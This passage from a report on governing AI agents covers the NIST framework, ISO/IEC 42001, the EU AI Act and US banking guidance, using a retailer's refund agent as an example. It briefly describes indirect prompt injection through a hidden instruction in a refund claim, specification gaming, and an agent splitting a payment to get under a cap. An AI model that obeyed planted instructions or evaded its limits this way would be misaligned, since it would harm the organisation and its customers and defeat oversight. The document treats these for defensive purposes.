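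NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has resolved how to specify a tolerance. However, it sets one limit that does not depend on the organisation's preferences. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), when a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risk. This limit would apply to few refund agents, and it does not help an organisation choose between a cap of 50 dollars and a cap of 100.

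### From fully manual to fully autonomous

NIST comes closest to a scale in the framework's appendix on how people and AI systems interact. The appendix describes arrangements that "span from fully autonomous to fully manual" and gives three examples. A system can make decisions by itself, defer to a human expert, or provide an additional opinion to the person who makes the decision. The appendix has no equivalent of the veto step in Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

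NIST writes that some systems may need no human oversight, such as models that improve video compression. Others "may specifically require" it, but NIST names none and offers no test for telling the two kinds apart. Video compression is an easy case because a badly compressed video does little damage. An organisation would most want guidance on the many less clear cases, such as the refund agent, which spends money and writes to strangers.

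In the appendix, NIST presents these points as matters for further consideration and research, and acknowledges how little was known about them. A person and an AI system together can do better than either alone, but in some conditions, such as judgements based on perception, the system can amplify human biases and make the joint decision worse. NIST also calls for more study of how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge a system's output. It suggests collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule deployed systems.

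The retailer can easily collect such data by recording each refund that a clerk rejects and the reason. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is accurate or that the clerk has stopped reading the refunds before approving them. To tell which, the retailer would need to check a sample of approved refunds independently.

### Where the revision stands

NIST's own pages show no published "AI RMF 2.0", although several websites describe one. On its main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST offers version 1.0 for download and says a revision is under way. A banner above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) also describes the revised version as "in progress". Neither page gives a publication date for the revision.

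Under NIST's numbering rules, only a major revision changes the first number, so the next version could be either 1.1 or 2.0. NIST also promised to list every change in a version control table. If a supplier tells the retailer that its agent conforms to "AI RMF 2.0", the retailer should ask to see the document.

Some of the planned changes are public. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the twelve outcomes in the table mentions these subjects, but Govern 3.2, on human roles, belongs to a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so NIST may move or renumber it. Organisations that cite outcomes by number in their policies would benefit from recording the framework version too. Separately from this revision, NIST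 had planned a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

### Profiles, standards and overlays

A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector. NIST published a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024, which describes risks specific to systems that produce text, images and other content, and proposes actions to address them. According to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the profile's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where material came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Testing and disclosure are as useful for a refund agent as for a chatbot, but provenance is less useful because the retailer already knows where a wrong payment came from.

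On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note outlining its plans for a second profile, on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The profile will point operators towards particular risk management practices, but they cannot yet follow it.

NIST's work on agents as such began in earnest in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February, gives the aims as confident adoption, secure operation on users' behalf and smooth interaction between systems. It also mentions American dominance in the technology. The initiative has three strands:

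- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and maintaining American leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents communicate with each other and with other software;
- research on agents' security and identity, where NIST has also issued a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and as a contribution to industry-led standards. The centre in charge also planned listening sessions on obstacles to adoption in finance, health care and education. The centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its current name, which includes "Super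 Intelligence", the term that federal agencies must use for AI.

The most specific help for organisations with agents may come from a separate project on control overlays. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls from which organisations choose those that suit their computer systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, that NIST derives by tailoring a standard baseline. An organisation could start from the overlay for its type of system instead of working through the whole catalogue.

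NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, still presents both agent overlays as proposals. The only outline available for discussion, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. The October update changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, so older articles about COSAiS refer to the same work.

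Even finished overlays would address only part of the retailer's question, because their purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could help to stop an outsider from taking over the refund agent or reading its records, but would not help the retailer decide whether the agent's judgement is good enough for a 200-dollar claim.

### What respondents told NIST about agent security

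In January 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, with responses due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The request covered attacks by outsiders and also "specification gaming", in which a model that nobody has tampered with meets its goal as literally stated, but in an unwanted way. For example, if the retailer told its agent to settle complaints as fast as possible, the agent might pay every claim.

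More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive replies. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest for the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), found that respondents most commonly wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were among those who held this view. Respondents also widely regarded agents as different in kind from chatbots and ordinary software. Boston Consulting Group wrote that, with agents, the security question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute.

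There was broad agreement that the main threat is indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a customer's refund claim could include a document with a hidden instruction to approve the maximum amount. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

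Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others concluded that at least one check must happen outside the model, in ordinary software that applies a fixed rule. For example, the retailer's payment system could reject any refund larger than the original price, whatever the model had read. Respondents most often recommended combining three measures: giving the agent only the access it needs (least privilege), isolating it from other systems, and applying controls while it runs. They considered continuous monitoring essential but thought the standards for it were immature.

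Several companies wanted human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. The electronic signature company Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without any checkpoint. Their view fits with setting different approval rules for different actions, but the digest reports no common threshold for involving a person.

Respondents agreed less on how the controls should work. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines, because containers share the core of the host computer's operating system. Many respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, but several promoted their own designs. Some firms sell the type of control they recommended, so their agreement that organisations need such controls is weaker evidence than the attack results, which show that a model's own refusals are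 not a sufficient barrier.

Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be reliable between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. At the retailer's 5,000 refunds a month, the lower figure would allow five failures a month and the higher one about one failure in 20 months. A shop might well accept less reliability than either, because a wrong refund does less harm than a power cut.

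Respondents also differed in how much direction they wanted. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions, while others requested standard tests, a shared database of AI vulnerabilities and a fixed enforcement layer. These positions are not strictly opposed, since NIST could recommend all of these measures without making any compulsory. But Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary standards stay voluntary in practice, because they expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam take this warning seriously but think the market is currently too fragmented for one firm's preferences to define the framework. They see more danger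 in identity standards, where the firm whose design NIST chose could gain a lasting advantage.

Anthropic and Microsoft said that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to be in a system and does harm there. Two later documents address parts of what respondents asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" that requires no attacker. This guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against those attacks, with comments open until 18 December.

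## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage the AI systems they develop, sell or use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Unlike NIST's framework, it sets requirements an outside auditor can check, and an organisation that meets them can obtain a certificate.

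ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks itself and improves, rather than how a product must perform. A similar standard for bakeries would require each bakery to set a limit on burnt loaves, count them and act when the count went over the limit, but it would not say what the limit should be. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the official page for the standard, describes it as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation rather than a study of particular applications. If the online retailer gets a certificate, it will therefore cover the retailer's procedures, not the refund agent.

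The requirements are the same in every country that has adopted the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes, and Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) describes an identical Australian edition. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of the European version.

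### The cycle in clauses 4 to 10

The standard follows the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation decides what to do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Clauses 1 to 3 contain only preliminaries and definitions.

Clauses 4 to 7 cover the "plan" step. Under clause 4, the organisation works out its circumstances, its role in relation to each AI system, and which of its activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 6 covers objectives, risks and effects on people, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and records. Clause 8 (operation) is the "do" step, clause 9 (performance evaluation) is "check" and clause 10 (improvement) is "act". ISO's other management system standards have the same clause structure, so a company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 on information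 security can add AI to its existing procedures.

In clause 4.3, "scope" means the part of the organisation that the management system covers, not what an AI agent may do on its own. A retailer could, for example, leave its customer service department outside the system.

### One decision, clause by clause

Suppose a clerk approves every refund the agent proposes, and the head of customer service wants the agent to pay refunds of up to 50 dollars by itself.

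Before assessing this plan, the retailer needs criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks (clause 6.1.1). It might keep its limit of 1,000 dollars a month in wrong refunds. Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment that considers the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood where possible, and compares the result with the criteria. Suppose that customers make 3,000 successful claims a month, each for up to 50 dollars and averaging 25 dollars, and that 1% of the agent's payments in a trial were wrong. The retailer would lose 750 dollars a month, which is within the limit. But an assessment based only on the trial would leave out the risk that customers learn nobody checks small claims. If the error rate then rose to 2%, the retailer would lose 1,500 dollars a month.

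The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 concerns effects on people and society, and must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Its results feed into the risk assessment, although the risk assessment comes earlier in the standard. The accompanying guidance mentions the needs of children, disabled people, elderly people and workers. The retailer might therefore consider a blind customer whom the agent asks for a photograph, and the clerks whose jobs will change.

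Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which is what the organisation does about the risks it has found. The retailer might build the 50-dollar cap into the payment system, add a daily total and have a clerk check a sample of payments. It must compare these measures with the standard's own list of controls to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Their approval is the closest thing in the standard to a formal grant of autonomy, but one plan may cover many systems. Unless somebody writes the 50-dollar cap into the plan, the managers may approve it without considering the figure.

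Once the agent is paying refunds, clause 8 applies. The retailer has to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and keep control of services it buys from outside. It must also repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and after certain changes. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but clause 8.4 requires a new impact assessment when they "are proposed to occur". If a supplier replaces the agent's model without telling anyone, clause 8.2 plainly applies but clause 8.4, read literally, may not, though a careful retailer would repeat both assessments.

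Neither clause defines "significant". The guidance on impact assessments lists a significant change in "the level of automation" as a possible reason to carry one out, and an annex on sources of risk also mentions the level of automation. Removing the clerk's approval is such a change, even if the model and tools stay the same. But the standard has no scale for these levels. The retailer therefore needs its own definition of a material change, meaning one large enough to call for a new assessment. The definition should cover changes to approval rules as well as to the model, tools, data or purpose.

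Under clause 9, the retailer decides what to measure, how to measure it, and when to analyse the results (9.1). Internal auditors check whether the management system meets both the standard and the retailer's own rules, and whether it works in practice (9.2). They have to be impartial, so the head of customer service should not audit the refund agent. Top management then reviews the whole system at planned intervals, using audit findings, monitoring results and trends in failures (9.3). With dozens of AI systems to consider, top management could complete this review without discussing the 50-dollar cap.

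Clause 10.2 requires corrective action when there is a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement, so how much it covers depends on how well the retailer wrote its rules. If the agent splits a 135-dollar claim into three payments of 45 dollars, that is a nonconformity only if the rules limit the total for each order. The retailer must then deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, make any change needed and check later that it worked. It might lower the cap or bring back the clerk, but the standard does not specify either.

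### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

A control is any measure that keeps a risk at a certain level or changes it. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | Subject | For the refund agent, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 | 3 | Policies | A rule on which departments may use agents |
| A.3 | 2 | Roles and the reporting of concerns | A way for clerks to report bad decisions in confidence |
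| A.4 | 5 | Data, tools, computing and people | A list of the systems the agent can reach |
| A.5 | 4 | Effects on people and society | An assessment of wrongly refused claims |
| A.6 | 9 | The system's life cycle | Tests before launch, then monitoring and logs |
| A.7 | 5 | Data | Checks that order records are accurate |
| A.8 | 4 | Information for users and others | A notice that the customer is writing to an AI system |
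| A.9 | 3 | Use | A statement of what the agent is for |
| A.10 | 3 | Suppliers, customers and other parties | A contract term on model updates |

Annex B gives guidance on each Annex A control under the same number, with B in place of A. It uses the first number in each group for the group's objective, so B.9.1 is an objective and the controls on use run from A.9.2 to A.9.4. A supplier that reports applying "control A.9.1" has probably relied on an inaccurate summary.

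Organisations can leave out some of the 38 controls, but they must write a Statement of Applicability that lists the controls they consider necessary, including any of their own, and justifies what they have included and left out. A retailer that buys a finished agent might exclude A.7.6, on preparing data, because it prepares none, but it would struggle to justify excluding event logs if the agent spends money.

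Annex B is much less binding. An organisation can adapt or replace its guidance, and does not have to explain in the statement which parts it has left out. The passage on levels of automation is part of this guidance, under control A.5.2. So two retailers could both list A.5.2 in their statements even if only one reassesses an agent's impact when the agent stops asking clerks for approval.

### Controls on use, monitoring, logs and suppliers

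Control A.9.2 requires an organisation to define and document its processes for responsible use. The guidance mentions "required approvals" for using a system at all, alongside considerations such as cost, sourcing and law. A retailer could meet this control with a form that a director signs once, before the agent starts work, and would not need a clerk to approve refunds.

The guidance on A.9.3, which covers objectives for responsible use, is more directly relevant to autonomy. It advises organisations to decide at which stages to include "meaningful human oversight". The options include having reviewers check outputs, with the authority to override them, and considering whether automated decisions are appropriate at all. The people involved need training and should understand the system's instructions. The guidance offers no test for when automated decisions are appropriate, but it suggests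 that the impact assessment can help organisations decide how much oversight a system needs.

Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to use a system according to its intended uses and documentation. If the supplier's manual describes an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, letting it pay refunds without approval would depart from the intended use. But the control sets no limit if the manual describes an agent that pays refunds of any size. The guidance also tells organisations to alert their own staff and the supplier if correct use still raises concerns about the effects on people.

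Control A.6.2.6 covers operation, monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The guidance recommends watching for general errors and for changes in performance. Performance can change even in a system that does not learn from new data, because the cases it receives can change. The guidance also recommends setting acceptable values for each measure, partly by comparison with how people did the work before.

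One measure the guidance mentions is the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in a single number between 0 and 1. If TP is the number of valid claims the agent pays, FP the number of invalid claims it pays and FN the number of valid claims it refuses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are valid. An agent that pays 760 of them and 20 invalid ones has an F1 score of about 0.962. An agent that pays 780 valid claims and 40 invalid ones scores about 0.963. Despite the similar scores, the first agent wrongly refuses 40 customers and the second only 20, but the second loses the retailer more money by paying more invalid claims. Under the guidance, organisations should choose the measure according to the impact of each kind of error, which here would mean tracking wrongful refusals and invalid payments separately.

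Under A.6.2.8, an organisation decides when to keep event logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. A log with only these items would leave out too much for an agent. Three payments of 45 dollars are each within the intended range, so the retailer would also need to record every payment, the order it belongs to and who, if anyone, approved it. The standard doesn't set how long logs must be kept, which depends on the system's intended use, the organisation's policy and the law.

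A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. The refund agent may involve a model developer, a company that built the agent, a payment provider and the retailer. The retailer should settle who announces a change of model, who can stop payments overnight and who compensates a customer. A.10.3 covers the choice and monitoring of suppliers. Under its guidance, organisations should require corrective action when a supplier's system does not perform as intended. A small retailer may have little power to insist on this with a large AI company, so it may have to rely on limits in its own payment system.

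### How NIST's outcomes match the clauses

An organisation that follows both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work. NIST has a crosswalk that matches each of the framework's outcomes with clauses of the standard and sections of Annex B, though some of the matches are approximate.

| NIST outcome | Counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5, risk tolerance | 6.1.1 | Closely. Both leave the amount to the organisation |
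| Map 3.3, application scope | 4.3 and B.5.2 to B.5.5 | Partly. Clause 4.3 is about the reach of the management system, not the purpose of an AI system |
| Map 3.5, human oversight | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7 and B.8.2 | Partly. The list omits B.9.3, which has the most detail on human reviewers |
| Measure 2.4, monitoring | 9.1, B.6.2.6 and B.6.2.8 | Closely |
| Manage 1.1, decision to proceed | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.4 and B.9.2 to B.9.4 | Loosely. ISO and IEC spread the decision over several controls |
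| Manage 2.4, switching a system off | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 and B.9.4 | Loosely. The ISO/IEC passages deal mainly with design, documents and information |

The last row matters most for an agent. The ISO/IEC passages include advice to tell users how to override a system and to document a plan for failures, which might involve turning off some features. None of them requires a working, tested off switch. A retailer that relied on its ISO/IEC paperwork to meet Manage 2.4 could have a description of how to stop the agent that it had never tried.

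NIST made the crosswalk from the final draft of the standard, and a few of its labels are wrong. For example, B.3.2 covers roles and responsibilities, but the crosswalk calls it "Management review inputs", which is the title of clause 9.3.2. Anyone who copies a reference from the crosswalk should check it against the published standard.

### Certification and surveillance audits

Certification is optional. Standards Australia explains that an organisation can apply the standard for its own purposes or ask a third party to assess its compliance, and that the standard does not cover certification arrangements. Independent companies called certification bodies carry out the audits and issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, sponsored listings beside SIST's edition pair the certifier BSI with the British accreditation body, UKAS, and Bureau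 Veritas with the French one, COFRAC. A certifier may be accredited only for other standards, so a buyer should check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

The general rules for certifying management systems are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under its 2015 edition, auditors first review the organisation's documents and readiness, then return to check whether people do what the documents describe. If the organisation passes, its certificate lasts three years. The auditors carry out surveillance audits at least once a calendar year. These need not cover the whole management system, but the auditors always check internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and the correction of earlier failures. Before the certificate expires, they carry out a fuller audit to renew it.

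ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The responsible committee, SC 42, agreed to put the project to a ballot in autumn 2022, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unofficial guide, reports that the standard came out in 2025 and made certification credible in the second half of that year. It also reports that Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and IBM Granite, UiPath and Changi Airport followed. On this account, Anthropic's certificate predates the new standard, so anyone relying on an early certificate should ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new rules.

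### What an auditor can conclude about an agent's freedom

An auditor can check whether the retailer assessed the risk of unapproved refunds, whether a manager accepted that risk, and whether the controls in the Statement of Applicability are in use. If the plan sets a $50 cap but the payment system allows $100, the auditor can record a nonconformity. The auditor can also record one if the retailer stopped requiring the clerk's approval, classed this as a significant change under its own rules, and did not reassess the risk.

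Some of these findings rest on samples. Suppose that 1% of the agent's payments break the cap and an auditor examines 60 payments at random. The auditor has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of missing every violation, and would need to examine about 300 payments to reduce that chance to 5%. Reading the payment system's settings, or trying to make a payment of 51 dollars, would give stronger evidence that the cap works than a small sample of past payments.

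ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for what an AI agent may pay without approval. One retailer could set the cap at 50 dollars and another at 5,000, and both could hold certificates, because each sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor does have some grounds for objecting to a reckless or poorly reasoned cap. Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment to produce valid results and to consider consequences for individuals, so an assessment that counted the retailer's losses but ignored its customers' would not conform. The organisation must also commit to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones.

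A certificate also applies only to what its scope covers, so one for the retailer's marketing department is no evidence about refunds. A model developer's certificate doesn't cover the retailer, which chose the agent's tools and limits. A customer or business partner would learn more about how much freedom the agent has from the Statement of Applicability, the risk assessment and the agent's actual permissions, if the retailer will share them. Even then, the agent may have changed since the last annual audit.

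### Vocabulary, control and oversight

ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary published in 2022. It distinguishes seven degrees of automation, from lowest to highest: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation, full automation and autonomy. A fully automated system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention. An autonomous one can also change its own goals or intended field of use without outside control or oversight. By this definition, a supplier could truthfully call a refund agent that pays every claim without approval "not autonomous", so a buyer should ask which definition the supplier is using. The vocabulary may change, since ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2024) went to committee members for study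 and a vote in October 2024.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers controllability, including how control passes between a system and a person. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. Handing over control involves more than pressing a button, because a clerk who takes over from the refund agent needs to know what it has promised the customer and whether a payment has already gone out, and needs enough time to find out.

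ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), gives guidance on how and when to assess an AI system's effects and how to document the results. It could help the retailer decide when a change in approval rules calls for a new assessment.

ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, is the companion document most relevant to autonomy. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring that extends TS 8200. The draft reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in November 2025. The German consultation ran until 16 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). An organisation should check whether a final edition exists before citing ISO/IEC 42105 in a policy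 or contract.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate document on the same subject, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and unlike ISO/IEC 42105 it is to contain requirements as well as guidance. BSI, the British standards body, issued a draft on 30 July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

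SC 42 has also begun work on assessing AI systems themselves, rather than the organisations that run them. It backed a joint working group on this with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Such assessments could show whether a refund agent performs well enough, which a management system certificate cannot show.

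None of these documents is specifically about AI agents, and it is unclear whether SC 42 has a project on them. At its April 2026 meeting, SC 42 considered a related proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise ways of testing generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the proposal came from Singapore and covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

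## What do laws and sector regulators add?

Laws impose duties that organisations must meet, whereas NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems, though not before December 2027. US banking regulators and the Singapore government have published non-binding guidance that covers AI agents. General laws on payments, privacy and consumer rights still apply to what an agent does, so a bank or retailer has legal duties even where no rule mentions agents.

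### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its oversight duties only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because Annex III lists its intended use. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses.

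Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems by what they are used for, not by how autonomously they act. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, while an agent that refunds broken lamps with nobody watching is not, because the annex does not mention refunds. The online retailer could still come under the Act if it let customers pay in instalments and had the agent judge who could afford to, because assessing creditworthiness is a listed use. Another AI system that scored how well the retailer's clerks review refunds would also be high-risk, because it would evaluate workers.

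An exception covers systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only preparatory work. An agent that checks whether a loan application has all its attachments might qualify, but not if it also builds a profile of the applicant.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The retailer would normally be a deployer. But if it gave a general-purpose agent a high-risk job, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties too. This could easily happen by accident, since a new instruction and a connection to a credit bureau may be enough to turn a customer service agent into a credit assessor.

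The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and it entered into force three days later. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The amendment postponed only part of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a larger role in enforcement.

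### What Article 14 requires of the design

Article 14 sets requirements for the system itself, so it applies mainly to the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

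As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

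Article 14 requires overseers to have these abilities, but it does not require anyone to approve an action in advance, except when a system identifies people by biometric data. A provider could therefore comply with a human on the loop, as long as that person could understand and stop the system. This requirement goes further than Manage 2.4 in NIST's framework, which covers the means of switching a system off and who is responsible for doing so, but not whether those people understand what the system is doing.

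### What Article 26 requires of the organisation

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the retailer asked a new clerk to supervise its credit agent but let only a manager overrule the agent, the clerk would lack the authority that the Act requires.

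The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This is a binding duty to withdraw autonomy, which neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 can impose. However, the deployer has to notice the risk first, and the Act does not set an error rate at which it must suspend an agent.

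Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system with a listed use makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is lower for small companies.

Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's measures. If the instructions call for "review by a qualified employee", a retailer decides how many employees to assign and how many cases each one handles. An organisation could follow the wording of the instructions but give reviewers too little time, though it would then be hard to argue that they had the necessary support.

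### Hundreds of steps between checks

Suppose the retailer's credit agent works through 40 applications overnight, taking ten steps on each, such as reading payslips, querying a credit bureau and estimating spare income. In the morning an employee finds a log of 400 completed steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.999^400). Reading the log at 15 seconds a step would take 100 minutes.

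Article 14 sets no interval between checks. It also does not settle what counts as an agent's "output", which the overseer must be able to override or reverse. If every step is an output, the employee needs a way to undo each one, whereas if only the credit decision counts, the employee needs to be able to change it before it affects the applicant. Oversight under the Act is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours concentrating on the decision, because a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a badly written database query.

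The employee still has to pay some attention to the other steps, because the overseer must be able to detect anomalies and some steps have effects of their own. In some countries, a formal credit check leaves a record that other lenders can see. An agent that ran the same check five times could damage an applicant's prospects before making any decision.

The retailer could let the agent gather information overnight but hold every refusal until an employee has reviewed it. Ordinary software could cap the number of credit checks and alert a supervisor if the agent exceeded its usual number of steps. The employee would also need the payslip and the bureau's report, not just the agent's summary. These measures are a plausible way to comply, but no court or regulator has ruled on them because the duties do not apply yet.

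The stop button needs similar planning. If a supervisor halts the agent after it tells a customer that the loan is approved but before it records the loan, the customer has been promised a loan that the retailer has no record of. To halt in a safe state, the agent would have to complete or cancel the application in progress, and its developer would have to build that in beforehand.

If an agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene and does things that nobody can reverse, a stop button alone is not effective oversight. The provider would have to slow the agent down, restrict its tools or keep it out of high-risk uses. Article 14 therefore limits autonomy indirectly by ruling out high-risk systems that people cannot effectively oversee, although it sets no maximum number of unsupervised steps.

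### Why US model-risk guidance left agents out

EU banks meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI, so American banks look first to their own regulators, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies gave no other reason. They planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

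Agents are hard to fit into the guidance, perhaps because it defines a model as something that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. If a credit model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can later compare the prediction with the actual figure. An agent that reads a complaint, moves money and writes a letter produces no single estimate to check. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report that spring also warned that advanced AI is hard to explain and that the industry's approaches to validation were still evolving.

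The exclusion had limited legal effect because the guidance is not binding on any model. The bulletin says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". But the exclusion left banks without an agreed method for agents. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that every department, from procurement to internal audit, must now update its assumptions. It proposes testing whether a bank can immediately name the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Naming someone is useful, but that person also needs the power to change or stop the agent.

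### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" (SI) here is the federal term for AI. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. It covers ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

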